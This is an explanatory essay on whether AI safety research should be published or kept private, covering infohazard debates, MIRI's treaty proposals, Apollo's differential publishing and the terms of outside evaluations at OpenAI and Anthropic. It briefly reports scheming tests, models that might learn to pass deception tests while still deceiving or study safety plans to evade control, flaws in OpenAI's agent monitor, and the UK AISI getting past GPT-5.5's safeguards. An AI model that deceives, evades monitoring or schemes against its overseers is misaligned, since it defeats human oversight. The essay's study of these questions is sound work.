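Many commenters opposed the request, though several agreed that researchers should think harder before publishing. One had recently written posts about the basics of deep learning and believed they had helped readers make better decisions. He or she also thought people could not do their best thinking in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy. Another commenter replied that such posts did more harm than good, and that time was so short that a careless post might use up the last two days before a catastrophe.

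Leake had warned that research on making AI helpful was especially likely to help the wrong people. Habryka defended part of this argument, agreeing that a system can be helpful in the short term without being safe in the long term. He thought research on short-term helpfulness mostly let companies build dangerous systems faster and gave the market more reason to invest in them. This resembles his argument about RLHF, and it concerns a whole area of research more than any single discovery.

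Another comparison was with computer security, where researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the software flaws they find. A movement called antisec opposed publication because it gave attackers tools they could use immediately, but most of the profession now favours some form of disclosure. A commenter replied that AI was currently more like research that makes biological viruses more dangerous, because nobody could reliably defend against what others might build with the results. The reply is stronger for breakthroughs than for ordinary safety work. A company can usually fix a reported software flaw, but there is no comparable fix for a learning rule that anyone can copy.

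In the comments, Leake gave a milder account of the post's purpose, saying it was meant to make people think harder about whether to publish, because some gave it too little thought and some overestimated the benefits. One commenter wrote that people should publish anything they expect to help alignment more than capabilities, and Leake agreed. By that standard, even some of Leake's critics might tell the theorist not to publish her rule. They disagreed with Leake mainly about ordinary papers, which are much more numerous.

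### Does AGI still need a breakthrough?

In *My AGI safety research—2025 review, '26 plans*, Byrnes writes that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He believes this algorithm is different from large language models and more powerful, and that nobody yet knows how it works. He expects someone to eventually work it out from the brain or invent something similar, and AGI and superintelligence to follow.

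In *Foom & Doom 1: “Brain in a box in a basement”* (2025), Byrnes defends a scenario close to the one in the title, in which a small group builds a system that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than people. He says most safety researchers now consider this extremely unlikely or think events have already disproved it.

How much it matters whether an idea is published depends on who is right. If Byrnes is, AGI still requires an idea like the theorist's rule, and the longer rows of the table could be realistic. If companies can reach AGI by steadily improving language models, few single ideas will make much difference. The rapid progress of language models is evidence against Byrnes's view, though it doesn't prove that they can reach AGI. Soares made a similar point when he defended MIRI's secrecy in 2018.

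By 2025 MIRI's leaders considered voluntary secrecy insufficient and wanted legal restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in a book that year that it should be illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. MIRI's governance researchers then drafted an international agreement that would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model and restrict research on better training methods.

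The two kinds of restriction depend on each other. Suppose a treaty limits training to a tenth of the computing power that dangerous AI requires. If the theorist's rule cuts that requirement by a factor of 100, someone could train a dangerous system with a tenth of the legal limit. A treaty that limits only computing power would therefore weaken every time someone published a more efficient algorithm.

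Unlike a voluntary norm, a law would also bind people outside the community. But it would be hard to enforce, since inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a theorist working alone. Officials would also have to define the forbidden research. If Lucius is right that alignment and capabilities follow the same line of research, a ban on research into better learning algorithms might also stop researchers from studying how training gives networks their goals.

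## Can research be shared without being made public?

Researchers can share a risky result with some people without making it public. In April 2023, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed doing this for interpretability research through differential publishing, a policy of weighing safety against capabilities. Apollo Research adopted the policy three months later. The proposal also started the LessWrong discussion that Lucius, Casper and Nanda joined.

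### Choosing an audience

Hobbhahn and Chan listed four ways to share a result, each reaching more people than the one before:

- a private document for a few people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential
- a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment
- a paper in a public online archive, which academics take more seriously than a blog post
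- a paper at a major conference, which reaches the most mixed readership

Promoting a result can spread it much further than its author planned. Nanda studied "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples. His work spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it became popular.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar topics. A private document can reach many of them. A larger audience mainly brings benefits that are harder to measure, such as new recruits, or that go to the author, such as citations. Sharing work with a few people first therefore sacrifices less of the benefit to safety research than it might seem to, and it lets the author put off wider sharing, which can't be undone.

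They thought the riskiest results were basic insights into how networks work, because these could change how people design or train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model seemed safer to them, and another example of a known mechanism seemed to carry very little risk. They advised anyone who was unsure to ask someone more senior. But they also expected the results most useful for alignment to be the most useful for capabilities, so their advice is clearest for minor results, where the decision to publish matters least.

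Hobbhahn and Chan also wanted researchers to withhold some tests, for a reason unrelated to capabilities. If a lab trains its models against a published test for deception, the models may learn to pass it while still deceiving people in ways the test doesn't cover. Another worry is that future AI models will read published safety plans and learn how people intend to test and control them.

### A test result and a method for reading algorithms

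In July 2026, Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn went on to direct, reported on its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Apollo has also published attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network's parameters into simpler parts so that researchers can work out what each part does.

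Christiano's case for sharing tests and their results applies to the GPT-5.6 Sol finding, which barely helps engineers build a better model. One LessWrong commenter argued that Apollo's scheming tests were valuable only if Apollo published them, because their main purpose was to inform policymakers and the public.

The method's safety benefit comes mostly from the few people who can use it to study models. If it worked well on a frontier model, engineers could also use it to check whether a change in training had taught the model what they wanted, and so improve their models faster.

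Christiano's formula can help researchers each time they decide whether to widen the audience. The example below uses invented numbers, with X = 2, meaning that a day of acceleration cancels two units of safety progress.

| Audience added | Test result: extra safety, days of acceleration | Net value | Reading method: extra safety, days of acceleration | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private document | 1, 0 | 1 | 4, 0.1 | 3.8 |
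| Forum post | 1, 0 | 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Academic paper | 1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 2, 3 | −4 |
| Active promotion | 3, 0.5 | 2 | 1, 2 | −3 |

With these numbers, Apollo should promote the test result as widely as it can but publish the method only as a forum post. However, the post might spread to everyone whom a paper and active promotion would reach. If the chance of that is *p*, the post is worth 1 − 7*p*, so the method should stay in the private document once *p* is above about 14%.

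The risk of publishing a method also changes over time. Once the labs have an equivalent, publishing it no longer accelerates them, and the author can safely share it more widely, much as METR did with its agent transcripts.

One participant in the 2023 discussion raised the extreme case of a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in easily understood terms. Another, who favoured publishing nearly all interpretability research, was unsure whether this tool should be published. The main reason to publish was to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would have more or less completed that research already.

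### Who judges the risk?

Apollo Research's 2023 policy had three levels of privacy for projects, adapted from Conjecture's. New projects started at the most secret level, and Apollo planned to widen access in small steps. Hobbhahn normally decided each project's level after consulting the people who proposed it and sometimes a member of the security team.

Apollo Research soon used the policy. In an August 2023 job advertisement, it said it had a new approach to interpretability that it was not yet discussing publicly because the information might be hazardous. It could tell applicants only that their daily work would probably be similar to work on existing public projects. By May 2024, the interpretability team had published three papers, according to Apollo's review of its first year. It isn't clear whether any of them described the withheld approach, so outsiders can't tell how long the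 secrecy lasted or whether it did any good.

A researcher who works alone has nobody to make this decision with. Suppose five people independently discover the same dangerous idea, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If each first consults a colleague who catches half of such mistakes, the chance falls to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Consulting someone helps, but when several people have the same idea, one of them will often publish it even if all of them are careful.

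Casper agreed with Steiner that work too risky to publish is often best not done at all. His reason was that other people may still misuse or copy it. He made some allowance for work that helps more cautious developers stay competitive. He also thought that people who do risky work should not stand to profit from it, which would rule out many lab employees who own shares in their company.

Nanda agreed that most research that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing. He cared more about which projects researchers chose than about their publishing rules. But he recognized that researchers can't always tell in advance which work will be harmful. For example, Casper's advice would have come too late for the theorist with the learning rule.

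### Networks, promises and approved readers

Soares wanted a network of researchers from different organizations who would share their work freely with one another and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He said he would create a large interpretability community on these terms if he had "magic coordination powers". Its members would keep their work from the rest of the world until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

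Lucius suggested that if formal agreements and vetting weren't possible, researchers could make confidentiality agreements that relied on honour rather than law. He wanted them to start early, because building trust later might use up time when it was most valuable.

Another participant imagined a site like LessWrong where authors could approve each reader, possibly after the reader had signed a promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission. The participant couldn't quite picture it working, but thought parts of the idea might be useful. They also favoured invitation-only workshops as a way to recruit people without attracting capabilities researchers.

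A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would have let outsiders see the private research of one or more safety labs if they signed a confidentiality agreement, promised not to compete and accepted limits on what they published. They would not be paid or have to report to the lab, and the lab would pay little beyond its legal costs. The aim was to stop outside researchers from unknowingly repeating a lab's work.

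Nobody seems to have built Soares's network or the site with approved readers, although the members of a successful private network might not advertise it. Much of the cooperation between organizations has happened in public instead. For example, Casper, Nanda and people from rival labs all worked on the review of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published.

The rival labs Anthropic and OpenAI have also coordinated when to publish. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how they agreed in early summer 2025 to test each other's models for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people misuse AI. The labs released their findings in parallel on August 27. But the models they tested were already public, so the exercise required much less trust than sharing an unpublished breakthrough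 would.

A private network would leave many independent researchers without a way to share their work privately. One participant in the 2023 discussion had a nearly finished interpretability paper that might have been risky, and offered to send it to a private group first if somebody provided a link. The person who imagined the site with approved readers had no better suggestion for independent researchers and small organizations. Newcomers usually earn trust by publishing good work, which is difficult if they have to be trusted first.

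Promises are also hard to enforce. A member who uses a shared idea at work might leave no evidence, and might forget where the idea came from. People also change employers. One contributor to Sharkey and colleagues' review did the work before joining Anthropic, according to a footnote. Suppose a network has 50 members, a tenth of them change jobs each year, and a fifth of those join a team working on capabilities. One person a year would then take what they learned from the network to such a team. A legal agreement can still apply after someone changes jobs, but it can't make them forget what they learned. The network could exclude everyone at frontier labs, but it would lose many of the people who know the most about advanced models.

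### What outside evaluators can publish

Confidential sharing is already routine when outside evaluators test a lab's models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators, like labs, have secrets to protect, such as their test questions, and want arrangements that protect both sides. Apollo suggested some in 2023, including guarded rooms at the lab with no outside network connection, and software that would run a test while hiding the model's parameters from the evaluator and the test from the lab.

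From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. By then OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

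Later in 2026, METR completed a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes the review's terms and quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, including Apollo. Mowshowitz discusses those agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms of these arrangements differ most in how much the evaluators can say about what is missing.

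| Review | What the public gets | What evaluators can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | A broad summary | They can't disclose redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic | A report without most of the evidence METR found most informative | That redactions exist, and whether a finding depends on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two planned reports, with possible redactions | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

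METR's review of Anthropic is an exception to the idea that test results are usually safe to publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. Anyone judging the danger would want to know this, but the evidence included details of Anthropic's training methods and efficiency that rivals could use. The public version gives benchmark data for the first finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers largely have to trust METR about the second. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, so that people with the power to act could read it without rival labs seeing it.

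Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Another of the four organizations, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

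Three safety researchers said the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, reportedly for improperly sharing information during a collaboration with outside safety researchers. They were in a dispute with the company, but the restrictions they objected to are real. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make the remaining employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

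Government institutes also face limits. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final version of those safeguards.

Some safety findings may never reach an outside evaluator. Tan (2026) guesses in *Notes* that the labs have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can't publish because it is too closely tied to secrets about how they train their models. He suspects this is why Anthropic gave so little detail about how it shapes the motivations of its model Claude. If he is right, safety researchers elsewhere may be spending years on problems that a lab has already solved.
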